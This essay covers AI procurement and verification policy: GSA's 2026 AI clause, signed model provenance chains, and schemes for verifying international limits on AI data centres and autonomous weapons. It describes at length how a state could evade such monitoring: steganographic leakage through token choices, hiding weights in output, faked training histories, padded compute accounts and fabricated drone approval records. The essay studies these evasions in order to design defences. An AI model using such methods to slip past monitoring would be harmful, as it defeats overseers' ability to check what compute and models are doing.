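GSA released a first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March 2026, a week after the government cut off Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that federal policy was already to "maximize the use" of American AI. The draft went further, requiring contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as those developed and produced in the United States. It also banned "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

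Within 30 days of winning a contract, a contractor had to disclose every AI system it used to perform the work. It also had to disclose whether anyone had adapted those systems to a foreign or commercial compliance framework. The contractor was also responsible for its "Service Providers", meaning anyone who directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI, including companies that had never dealt with the government.

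The draft clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose", wording similar to what Anthropic had refused to accept from the Pentagon. The AI would not have been allowed to refuse a request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies", and the clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms. The surveillance term in the imaginary licence is such a policy, so an agency could have disregarded it for any lawful surveillance. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the refusals trained into M would have remained, but an agency could have argued that the supplier had to remove filter F.

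### What contractors objected to

The law firm Crowell & Moring could not tell whether "produced" in the United States meant that the code was compiled there, as under older trade rules, or something stricter. "Developed" is no clearer for a model that an American company trained using a method from a Canadian paper and a dataset from a German university.

Contractors also doubted that they could answer for their suppliers. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* describes a company of 200 people that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would certify that its AI provider complied with every provision, though its only agreement with that provider is click-through terms it can't negotiate. The company has no right to inspect anything and is too small a customer to demand that right.

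Open-weight models raised a further difficulty, because someone who publishes weights has no contract with most of the people who download them. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, said the duties that the revised June draft passed on to open-weight developers were unworkable. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and NVIDIA objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. All three had a commercial interest, since they sell products that use such models or the chips that run them. But Baker Botts' example would be just as awkward for a contractor that wanted to comply.

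### The June revision

GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June, which would require contractors to "maximize" their use of models that meet certain criteria. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists these criteria. A company incorporated in the United States and subject to its law must develop, manage and operate the model. No foreign government may have the power to compel disclosure of government data. Companies directed, influenced or controlled by an adversary government, such as China's or Russia's, may not develop or operate the core model. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research, are acceptable if they create no security risk or foreign control.

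The table compares the three versions on the points that matter most for checking.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | American AI only | Maximise use of models under US control | Keeps requirements on origin and foreign control, with exceptions for some open models |
| Foreign components | Banned | Allowed if incidental and low-risk | Open-source components exempt from the duty to pass these requirements on |
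| Disclosure | All AI systems, within 30 days of award | Adaptations to foreign rules, within 30 days of award; new or replaced models, 30 days ahead | Includes notice within 7 days of a material loss of safeguards or accuracy |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties follow whoever handles government data |

Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) lists the notices kept in the June revision, and the general inventory of AI systems is not among them. A contractor would still have to report a new model but might not have to provide a complete list at the start. That would make origin harder to check, because a notice of change is hard to interpret without a list of what was in use before.

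Lawyers disagree about whether the June draft kept the ban on refusing requests. Jenner & Block and *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, report that GSA dropped it, but Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that stayed. All three agree that GSA narrowed the government's licence from any lawful purpose to the work described in the contract.

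The June draft also made it harder for a supplier to notice misuse. It required "eyes off" handling, in which software processes government data without any human reading it, and audit logs that record activity but not content. These rules protect agencies' data from suppliers, but they also mean that a supplier whose licence restricts surveillance would have no prompts to review. The same conflict arises with Cohere's encrypted service.

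### In force since October

GSA issued the final text of the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and were required to from 19 October. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA planned to include it in its main catalogue of standing contracts on 6 November (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). On 27 November, Zava (2026) still described formal rulemaking as a future step in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

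The final clause applies when the government buys AI. It generally excludes tools that a contractor uses only internally, so it usually wouldn't cover a programmer's coding assistant. This avoids much of the confusion over AI-assisted work that accompanied the Pentagon's removal of Claude.

NVIDIA had argued that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely accepted this for suppliers. A company now counts as a subcontractor under the clause only if it handles government data. Contractors must use best efforts to vet these companies, report a material violation within 72 hours, and show compliance through contract terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks. "Attestation" here means a company's written statement and involves no hardware.

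Who developed the model itself still matters. GSA distinguishes a fully open model, whose weights, code and training data are all public, from an open-weight model, which comes without the code and data. Contractors need not pass the origin requirements on for fully open models, but this exception does not cover open-weight models, which would include Kimi K2.5 and most of the well-known models that anyone can download.

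The reason for the distinction is that an outsider with the data and code can look for whatever might have given a model a hidden bias, while weights alone are very hard to interpret. But the developer of an open-weight model typically never handles government data, so it isn't a subcontractor and owes the contractor no attestation. The contractor therefore has to establish the model's origin without help from the developer, who knows most about it.

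In June, GSA had asked for comments on foreign owners who might covertly change a model "without changing the contracting entity". Weights on an American server can't change unless someone there changes them, and checking their hash would reveal the change. A hosted service with an American name and a foreign owner could change its model every night. A Chinese open-weight model may therefore do worse than such a service on origin but carry less risk of tampering.

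### A product that calls several models

Suppose the document tool in Baker Botts' example uses three models. A small open-weight model on the company's own server sorts the documents, and a hosted model summarises them. When that hosted service is busy, a marketplace sends the request to whichever provider is cheapest.

The company can examine the first model thoroughly because it has the file. It can hash the file, look for a published match and compare the weights with those of suspected ancestors. For the hosted model, it knows a name and perhaps a version number. Even an accurate name may not identify a model, because some developers, such as DeepSeek, change which model a name refers to. For the third route, the company may not know which provider answered or which other companies handled the request.

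GSA's March draft required AI products to summarise their "model routing decisions", and Jenner & Block report that the traceability rules were kept in June. Such a log would show, for example, that the tool sent a request to the marketplace at 10:42. But it would correctly identify the model that answered only if everyone who handled the request after that point reported the model accurately.

Small doubts also add up. If a declaration depends on six supplier statements, each 95% likely to be right and independent of the others, the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The easiest improvement is to use fewer suppliers. For example, a company that removed the marketplace from its government version would have much less to vouch for.

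Fine-tuned foreign models are the hardest case, because it may be unclear whether they count as foreign even when the facts are known. For example, Cursor, an American company, did most of the training for Composer 2 but started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Under the June criteria, a contractor would have had to decide whether Moonshot counts as a developer of the core model and whether it is subject to the Chinese government's "influence". I think a cautious contractor would treat such a model as foreign, since a trillion weights from another developer are hardly an incidental component. But a buyer who relied on Cursor's announcement would have had no reason to consider whether the model was foreign.

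### What a false declaration could cost

The clause itself lets the government penalize a contractor by suspending use of a model at any time or terminating a contract for cause. After such a termination, the contractor can be liable for the cost of removing the AI, but the final version caps that liability at 25% of the affected order, or $50,000 on a $200,000 order.

Fraud costs a company far more. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each claim. If the tool cost $200,000 and a court found it worthless to the government because of its origin, the damages would be $600,000. If every monthly invoice over two years counted as a claim, the penalties would add at least $336,000. Knowingly and wilfully making a false statement can also be a crime, punishable by up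 to five years in prison.

Under this law, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If a supplier deceives a contractor that made reasonable checks, the contractor has probably not committed fraud, though it may still have broken its contract. A contractor faces a much greater risk of liability for fraud if it certifies a model as American without asking about the name "kimi-k2p5" in its own logs. The supplier that lied can also be liable for causing the false claim, even if it never invoiced the government.

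The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could have affected the government's decision to pay. An agency that learned of a foreign component and kept paying would weaken its case. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, often between 15 and 30%. These suits may be the most effective check on declarations of origin, because the engineers who downloaded a model know where they got it.

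Under these rules, a contractor benefits from keeping evidence of what it asked its suppliers and what they answered. Signed model records would supply some of that evidence, and any later changes to them would be detectable.

### Signing the weights

The simplest record is a signature over the finished model. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, explains how to introduce such signatures. Large models come as many files, including the weights, the settings and the table that divides text into tokens, so a developer can list all the files with their hashes and sign the list. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed list to detect altered, added or missing files.

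The buyer still has to know whose key made the signature. An attacker can create a key, call it "Moonshot AI" and sign a doctored model with it. The open-source project Sigstore offers one solution. It replaces long-lived keys with certificates that last a few minutes and are tied to a verified account, such as a company's email address, and it records each signature in a public log. A developer that watches the log can spot signatures it didn't make, which would otherwise be hard to discover if someone broke into its account.

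A contractor could give the government the hash of every model it runs without handing over the files. The June draft let contractors withhold weights and trade secrets, and a hash discloses neither. If a dispute arose later, an inspector could use the hash to check whether the file on the server was the one the contractor had declared.

A signature on the finished model identifies who released it and shows that nobody has altered it since. Cursor could have validly signed Composer 2 on the day it was released without revealing anything about Kimi. *Signing ML Artifacts* therefore treats signing the model as a first step, after which organisations add links between the signatures and structured claims that software can check.

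### One model, three signed steps

Sharif's proposed chain of records shows how the links would work, though no standards body has adopted it. Chaining signed records is a much older idea, and other formats use it for ordinary software.

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes model B. An American company trains B further on legal documents and calls the result T. A hosting company compresses T, and the document tool uses the compressed version. Each party signs a record, here with hashes shortened to four characters:

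| Record | Signed by | Weights before | Weights after | What the signer states | Hash of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese developer | none | 7c1f | Trained from scratch; licence L | none |
| 2 | American company | 7c1f | e902 | Trained further on legal documents | b35d |
| 3 | Hosting company | e902 | 41ab | Compressed to 4 bits per weight | 08f6 |

A verifier works backwards:

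1. It hashes the weights on the server and gets 41ab, which matches record 3.
2. It checks the hosting company's signature. Record 3 gives the earlier weights as e902 and the previous record's hash as 08f6.
3. It hashes record 2, gets 08f6, and checks the American company's signature. This record leads back to 7c1f and to record 1, whose hash is b35d.
4. It checks the Chinese developer's signature on record 1, which has no predecessor.

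The verifier now knows that all three parties tell a consistent story, and that the model in the tool began in China.

If record 2 is missing, the verifier has a valid record from the host and perhaps one from the Chinese developer, but nothing connects e902 with 7c1f. The host's record doesn't show whether T was derived from B, from Llama or from no earlier model, so the verifier should conclude that the origin is unknown. A contractor under pressure to finish a form might be tempted to write "American", because the American company is the earliest one it can trace. If the weights of B and T are both available, the verifier can use the tests for undeclared ancestry to check whether T came from B.

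A false record does more damage than a missing one. Suppose the American company throws away record 1 and signs a new one stating that it trained T from scratch. The host builds on that record in good faith. The verifier then finds two valid records and reports that the model is American, because a signature doesn't show whether a statement is true.

The signature still has some value here because the company can't later deny what it stated or blame a typing error by the host. A prosecutor who obtains the training logs could compare them with a dated, signed false statement. That should deter a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but do little to deter one set up to disguise where models come from.

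A TEE could provide evidence for record 2 by hashing the weights before and after further training and signing the result, as one does for compression in an attestable audit. The slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured for protected training seems acceptable for a model meant for government work. But a TEE wouldn't detect that a company had loaded renamed weights at the start, so record 1 would still need other evidence.

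### A bill of materials

A chain describes one model, but the document tool contains three models, along with datasets and ordinary software. A bill of materials lists them all. Software companies have used such lists for years to quickly find which products contain a faulty component, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and training data.

For the tool, a useful list would give each model's name, version, hash, supplier, parent model and licence, and say when the tool calls it. The entry for the small sorting model could be complete. The entry for the hosted model would have no hash unless the provider supplied one, and the contractor couldn't check that hash without attestation from the machine running the model. The entry for the marketplace might have to list every model it could choose. Marking these gaps as unknown would be more honest, and more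 useful to a buyer, than filling in every box.

The list also goes out of date, and a contractor can report only the changes it learns about. To meet the clause's deadlines for notice, it would have to require its suppliers to report changes a few days earlier, or test the models itself.

GSA also reserved the right to run its own automated assessments, and the March draft required contractors to supply tools for testing the product as agencies use it. GSA wants these tests mainly to look for bias and errors, but the same access would let it run a two-sample test to detect a substituted model. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this combination of notice, early access to a replacement model and tests run by the buyer. The combination is probably the most practical part of the clause, because a buyer who can run tests doesn't have to take the whole declaration on trust.

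### A gate that refuses undocumented models

Records are of little use if nobody reads them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a gate, a program that checks the signed evidence about a model before the model may enter training or service. For the document tool, the gate might apply these rules:

1. The hash of the model matches the latest record.
2. Every signature is valid and comes from an organisation on an approved list.
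3. The chain has no gaps back to a first record.
4. The first record and all later ones satisfy the contract's rules on origin.
5. Every licence in the chain permits the intended use.

The gate rejects the model if it fails any rule, and a missing record counts as a failure. Without record 2, the compressed version of T fails the third rule. With the complete chain, it passes the third rule but fails the fourth if the contract excludes Chinese models. With the false record, it passes every rule.

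The fifth rule has to cover the whole chain because licence restrictions get dropped along the way. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt and colleagues traced models from Hugging Face into finished applications. In 35.5% of the cases where a model moved into an application, the new licence dropped restrictions in the old one. A gate that checked only the last licence would miss those restrictions. Checking every licence in the chain and applying the strictest can catch a model whose parent forbids military use, provided that someone has recorded the parent.

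Licence terms that depend on circumstances are harder to check automatically. Kimi K2.5's display requirement depends on a product's users and revenue, which aren't in any model file, so the gate can only stop for a person to check. Similarly, a gate can only compare the surveillance term with the purpose written on a form. It would refuse a project labelled as mass surveillance but admit the same project labelled as document analysis.

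A gate also needs to allow exceptions, since someone will eventually need an undocumented model urgently. If any engineer can override the gate, it will soon block very few models. A signed exception with a name, a reason and an expiry date at least leaves a record.

### How many models have records

Few models come with anything close to a full chain of signed records. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, but a publisher's signature is only the simplest of these records. Many models lack even unsigned documentation. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues found that 44% of about 75,000 models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. Those models accounted for about 90% of downloads, so a contractor that uses popular models will usually find some description, but is much less likely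 to find one for a version fine-tuned by an unknown user.

Requirements seem to increase signing more than advice does. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024), which covers Hugging Face and three other registries, found that mandatory signing increased the number of signatures, while publicity about attacks had little effect. GSA asks for attestations and documentation, and if it specified signed records, its suppliers would have a strong reason to produce them. But a sudden requirement would shut out many small firms, so GSA might begin with models that contractors run themselves, for which the evidence is easiest to collect.

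### The European Union's documents and logs

The EU's AI Act requires documentation regardless of where a model was developed. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation on training and testing, provide information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by August 2025. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

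Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model also takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Cursor would be well above that threshold if it offered Composer 2 in Europe. Its documentation would have to cover only its own changes, which again leaves the base model's history for someone else to document.

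The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Their makers have to prepare technical documentation before selling them and keep it for ten years. The systems must also record events automatically, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament and the member states backed those dates in the spring of 2026.

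The Act doesn't require cryptographic signatures on any of this, so the documents are declarations. Misleading the authorities can bring fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. But the logs can contain evidence of how a system was used, which GSA's declarations of origin lack. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as live face recognition, the logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. An inspector could compare such a log with the warrants for a given week. However, the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the agencies most likely to carry out secret surveillance may not have to keep these logs.

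## Agreements between states: data centres and autonomous weapons

Unlike a contractor that lies to GSA about a model and risks a fraud case, a government that breaks an agreement with a rival faces no court that can seize its records. It also owns the machines, employs the staff and may control the company that designed the chips. The verifier, which may be the rival government or an agency both sides accept, has to assume that the government being checked, its staff and the chip designer could all be working together to deceive it.

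Two long studies from July 2025 examine how such a verifier could check rules on AI data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, draws on 18 interviews with experts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from a similar project led at Oxford, deliberately assumes that both the technology and the politics will be difficult.

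### Four things to establish

Suppose two states agree to run powerful models only if the models have passed an agreed safety test, and only with filter F switched on. Following Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to establish four things about the host state, the one that owns the data centres:

1. Its machines really did the work it declared.
2. The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
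3. Its known data centres did no other work on a large scale.
4. It has no large data centres that it has kept hidden.

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these is easiest to get around, so the scheme is about as reliable as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues therefore look for several independent kinds of evidence for each. They describe six "layers": security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage.

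"Large" here means thousands of chips running for months. This threshold keeps inspectors out of universities and small companies, but it also misses many harmful uses. For example, a government could run a surveillance model on far fewer chips.

### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed record of a computation, stating which model, code or data it used. Under this agreement, a chip might sign something like this after answering a batch of prompts:

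| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Serial number | 48,213 |
| Model | Hash of M |
| Safeguard | Hash of filter F and its settings |
| Inputs and outputs | Hashes of each prompt and answer |
| Machines | 64 named chips |
| Computing time | 128 chip-hours |

If the verifier later obtains one of these answers, it can hash the text, find the certificate and confirm that M produced the answer with F in place. It can then look up M's test result, which an attestable audit would have tied to the same hash.

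Remote attestation shows what a machine has loaded at the time of the request. But certificates have to cover everything the chip does, so the chip must be unable to work without producing them. Baker and colleagues propose using secure boot, a feature that stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software would write the certificates and keep a count of them in storage that the host state can't alter. If the count is 50,000 and the host state hands over 49,990, the verifier knows ten are missing.

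The software also has to tell model weights from other data, although a chip handles both as numbers. The host state could label a forbidden model as a dataset, or train one and carry it out of the data centre hidden inside harmless-looking output. Baker and colleagues list this among the open research problems. They also describe a state that mixes ordinary chips into a cluster of certified ones and runs the secret work on the ordinary chips. Certified chips could guard against that by requiring a certificate from every chip they exchange data with.

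All of this relies on the chips being secure, and the TEE weaknesses that affect weight custody are worse when the attacker is a government, which might have had a back door designed into the chip. Inspectors looking for a back door would have to strip the chip layer by layer under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so they could examine only a random sample. If the existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

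### Recomputing a sample of the work

The verifier can avoid trusting the host state's chips by repeating some of the work on its own. For a training run, the host state saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and deposits hashes of the checkpoints and the training data. The verifier picks some intervals at random. For each one, it trains from the earlier checkpoint on the declared data and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the later checkpoint. To check a model's answers, the verifier can use the same recomputation methods as a tester checking a hosted model.

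If the host state has misreported 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion. The formula is the same as for canaries.

But a state could still give a false history for a result that the verifier can reproduce. It could train a forbidden model first, then construct data and checkpoints that make the model appear to come from permitted training. Baker and colleagues would add tests for data engineered in this way, though they don't know which tests would be enough. Faking the history would also take computing power that the state would have to hide, which makes cheating harder.

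### Where the checking happens

The host state will not send its best model to a rival's computers, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. The host state brings the data from which its hashes were computed, the verifier brings its secret tests, and only the results leave. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier secures and runs the machines, while people the host state trusts control the surrounding room, search everyone who leaves and block radio signals.

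A check that outputs only "pass" or "fail" can leak very little information. If the result is ambiguous, someone has to look more closely, and a human auditor will remember what they saw. One suggestion is to keep volunteer auditors in physical isolation. AI agents could do the inspection instead and have their memories wiped afterwards, but both governments would have to trust the agents.

Armed forces will want to keep even the location of some machines secret. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could examine before the military moved them to an undisclosed location. Monitoring equipment would have to travel with the containers, or the inspection would soon be out of date.

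### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed a way to collect evidence without a chip that both sides trust. Their device sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world:

1. A gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as spare address fields, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
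2. A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the contents of the packets and sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter on that line gives the host state a copy of the same light. The host state recomputes the hashes and confirms that no other information is leaving.
4. Months later, the verifier picks a hash. The host state has to produce the traffic behind it and show, in a secure facility, that its declared model generates exactly that traffic.

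A splitter is a passive piece of glass with no software, so it is much easier to inspect than a chip. Each side uses splitters to watch the processors it doesn't trust. Some of the overwritten fields need random values, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore each commit to a number, then reveal and combine the numbers, so neither can control the result.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, with one token per packet, and the model writes two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the host state has to keep both prompts to reproduce it. Hashing each packet separately would let the verifier read the answers, because there are only about 200,000 possible tokens and it could hash them all in advance.

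Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in Python but have not built it. The simulation handles about 39 megabits per second, while the 100,000-chip cluster in their estimates would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits per second, so speed is probably the smaller problem. Assuming very wasteful storage, a year of that cluster's output would take up about 1,260 petabytes, or €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. A small demonstration should cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

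The largest leak found is in the model's answers. Because rounding differs between machines, the verifier has to accept either of two nearly tied tokens, and the host state can encode a message by choosing between them. This carries only about 0.1 bits per token, but 200,000 busy chips produce 400 million tokens per second, so the host could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, could carry about a thousand bits a day.

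The remedy is to make the chips calculate the same way every time. Adding numbers in a fixed order slowed the model down in Horace He's experiment, but Cankaya and colleagues point to software that DeepSeek released in April 2026, which reportedly does this for a leading model with little loss of speed. If that proves true, the design's biggest weakness may be fixed fairly soon.

The gateway would still not prevent secret work inside the building. It would only make large results hard to get out, and some valuable results are small. The result of a month of forbidden experiments might fit in one sentence saying which training method works best. The design also assumes that the building has no other connection, such as radio or signals sent through the power lines.

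### Accounting for every chip-hour

To find secret work inside a known data centre, the verifier can add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips and a month of 720 hours:

10,000 × 720 = 7,200,000 chip-hours

If the month's certificates add up to 6,500,000 chip-hours, 700,000 are unaccounted for, or about 10%. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a comparable chip. Four months of such gaps would be enough to train a similar model.

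The host state says that the chips were broken or idle. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's rate of about one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, there would be 144 failures in this month. If each one takes an eight-chip server out of use for a day, the loss is about 28,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the gap. But in a large training run, one failure can stop every chip until the job restarts. If each of the 144 failures halted all 10,000 chips for half an hour, the loss would be 720,000 chip-hours, which would explain the whole gap. The verifier therefore needs to know what kind of work was running and whether all the chips stopped together.

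A power meter can help show whether a data centre's chips were idle during hours missing from its declared work. Suppose a data centre declares 6.5 million chip-hours of work and leaves 700,000 unaccounted for, and each chip draws 700 watts when busy and 70 when idle. The declared work should use 4,550 megawatt-hours. The missing hours would add 49 if the chips were idle and 490 if they were working, for a total of about 4,600 or 5,040. Any decent meter can detect that difference of nearly 10%. Estimating how much the declared work should have used is harder, because power use varies with the model and the software. If that estimate is off by 10%, the reading can't show whether the chips were idle.

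The host state could also exaggerate how many chip-hours its declared jobs take, leaving no gap between the declared total and the hours available. If it declares 100 chip-hours for every job that takes 90, its declarations can add up to the full 7,200,000 while 720,000 of those hours go to hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow. The verifier could time a sample of jobs on identical chips, but it would have to allow for unintended inefficiency, which is common.

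Small amounts of undeclared work will therefore probably escape these methods. Baker and colleagues accept this for sensors and network taps, because a verifier using them has to infer from outside what a chip is doing. Certificates could be more exact, but only if the chips are trustworthy. When the declared work doesn't match the evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty.

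### Data centres that nobody has declared

None of this helps if the forbidden work takes place somewhere else. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers hidden sites the part of verification most likely to fail. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

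Those figures are for owners who aren't hiding anything. If a state tries to conceal its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The low end is as big as the whole data centre in the accounting example. Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, public sources link 15.7 million to an owner, and they guess that about a million would remain unexplained after more work. Intelligence agencies may know of many chips that the public doesn't.

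New chips are much easier to track than existing ones, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced chips and only three companies make the fast memory they need. An agreement could track every new chip from the factory, and hidden existing chips would slowly become obsolete. The people who work on a secret project are another source of evidence. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. A secret project would need fewer people, and the number would fall as AI did more of the work, but it would still need people for physical tasks such as installing cooling.

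American export controls already test some of these checks. Inspectors visit data centres abroad to see whether exported chips are still there, and a 2026 indictment alleges that smugglers fooled them with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers. Avellar recommends checking that the machines work. Another proposal is to pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy, which is too little time to fetch them from a distant country. Auditors could check how chips are used by examining how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. Avellar rates this method as moderately effective, but considers comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business a weak check.

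### How soon it could work

The estimates of readiness vary a great deal:

| What | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Several months at the fastest | Harack and colleagues |
| Verifiable rules for data centres | Not today, but after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
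| New metering built into chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread | Ansari |

The last row comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which adopts an earlier estimate. Ansari argues that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least developed. By the time they are ready, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, so an agreement could no longer rely on there being only a few factories. Petrie and colleagues are more hopeful about the tamper-proof enclosure they designed for AI chips. They are confident that some version of it is feasible, though early ones might be less secure.

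This disagreement is partly only apparent, because Ansari's long timetable is for new features inside chips, which Harack and colleagues also expect to take years. They are optimistic because they would put the monitoring in network equipment, which older factories can make and both sides can inspect. This would provide less precise evidence than monitoring inside chips.

The main disagreements are about assumptions, including how much cheating an agreement can tolerate. If a violation takes 100,000 chips, a 10% error in the accounts and a few hidden sites of 1,000 chips don't matter much. As training methods improve, the same violation takes fewer chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to break down first. Harack and colleagues also assume rapid progress and training spread over many small sites, but they believe their scheme would survive because spies and satellites would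 keep states from hiding much. Koopmanschap and Barten have better evidence on that point, at least for small sites.

Another question is how secure the equipment must be. A device that no government can break into may be impossible to build. Ansari argues for a lower standard, borrowed from nuclear inspections, in which tampering is possible but leaves traces. That makes the problem much easier, provided inspectors can return regularly to look for them.

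The five-year estimate also starts only when governments begin a serious effort. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on hardware like Petrie's, and expected another $2 million to $10 million after a 2025 announcement. For comparison, the gateway's hard drives would cost €22.5 million for a single data centre. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until someone has built those layers and attacked them.

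### Why weapons are harder

Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. Unlike a data centre, a drone does not stay in one place, use a lot of power or send its results through a few cables, and its software is a military secret. One setting may also determine whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack. The company red lines on autonomous weapons ran into a similar problem, because the supplier could not see whether an officer had approved a strike.

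An inspector can learn what a drone is able to do by examining it, but showing whether a person approved a particular attack requires evidence from that attack.

### A sealed record of each attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to preserve such evidence in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on these weapons. For each engagement, the state would record the information shown to the operator, the order to attack and who gave it. It would keep the record secret but commit to it with a hash. If someone later alleged that a machine had attacked on its own, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the hash.

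The hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the commitment. To get evidence of human approval, the record also needs signatures in the right order. A modern version might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The drone sends a picture of the target and a fresh random number |
| 14:02:31 | The officer's key signs the picture, the number and the order to fire |
| 14:02:33 | The drone checks the signature and fires |
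| 14:02:40 | The control station sends a hash of the whole record to the treaty body |

If the drone's recorder can be trusted, investigators can use this record a year later to confirm that someone used the officer's key after the drone had found the target, because the signature covers the random number. A general order signed that morning would fail this check. The record also includes the picture the officer received, which matters if the target turns out to have been an ambulance.

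The record doesn't show that the officer looked at the picture or was even there, because a program that holds the key could wait 21 seconds and sign. The state could also let the drone fire on its own at 14:02:12, then make up the remaining entries before sending the hash at 14:02:40. It controls the drone, the clocks and the keys, so every signature would be valid, the hash would match, and the false record would look the same as a true one.

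A sealed recorder inside the weapon, with its own clock and key, would make this harder. The weapon could also have a lock that releases only after a valid signature. Investigators would then have to trust the recorder and the lock, which the state built or at least held.

Comparing many records may reveal more than studying one. If three officers apparently approved 400 attacks in an hour, each had at most 27 seconds per attack on average. Duty rosters, radio logs and interviews might show that one of them was on leave. Faking a single record is easy, but keeping thousands of fakes consistent with the military's other records is a lot of work, and many people would have to know about it.

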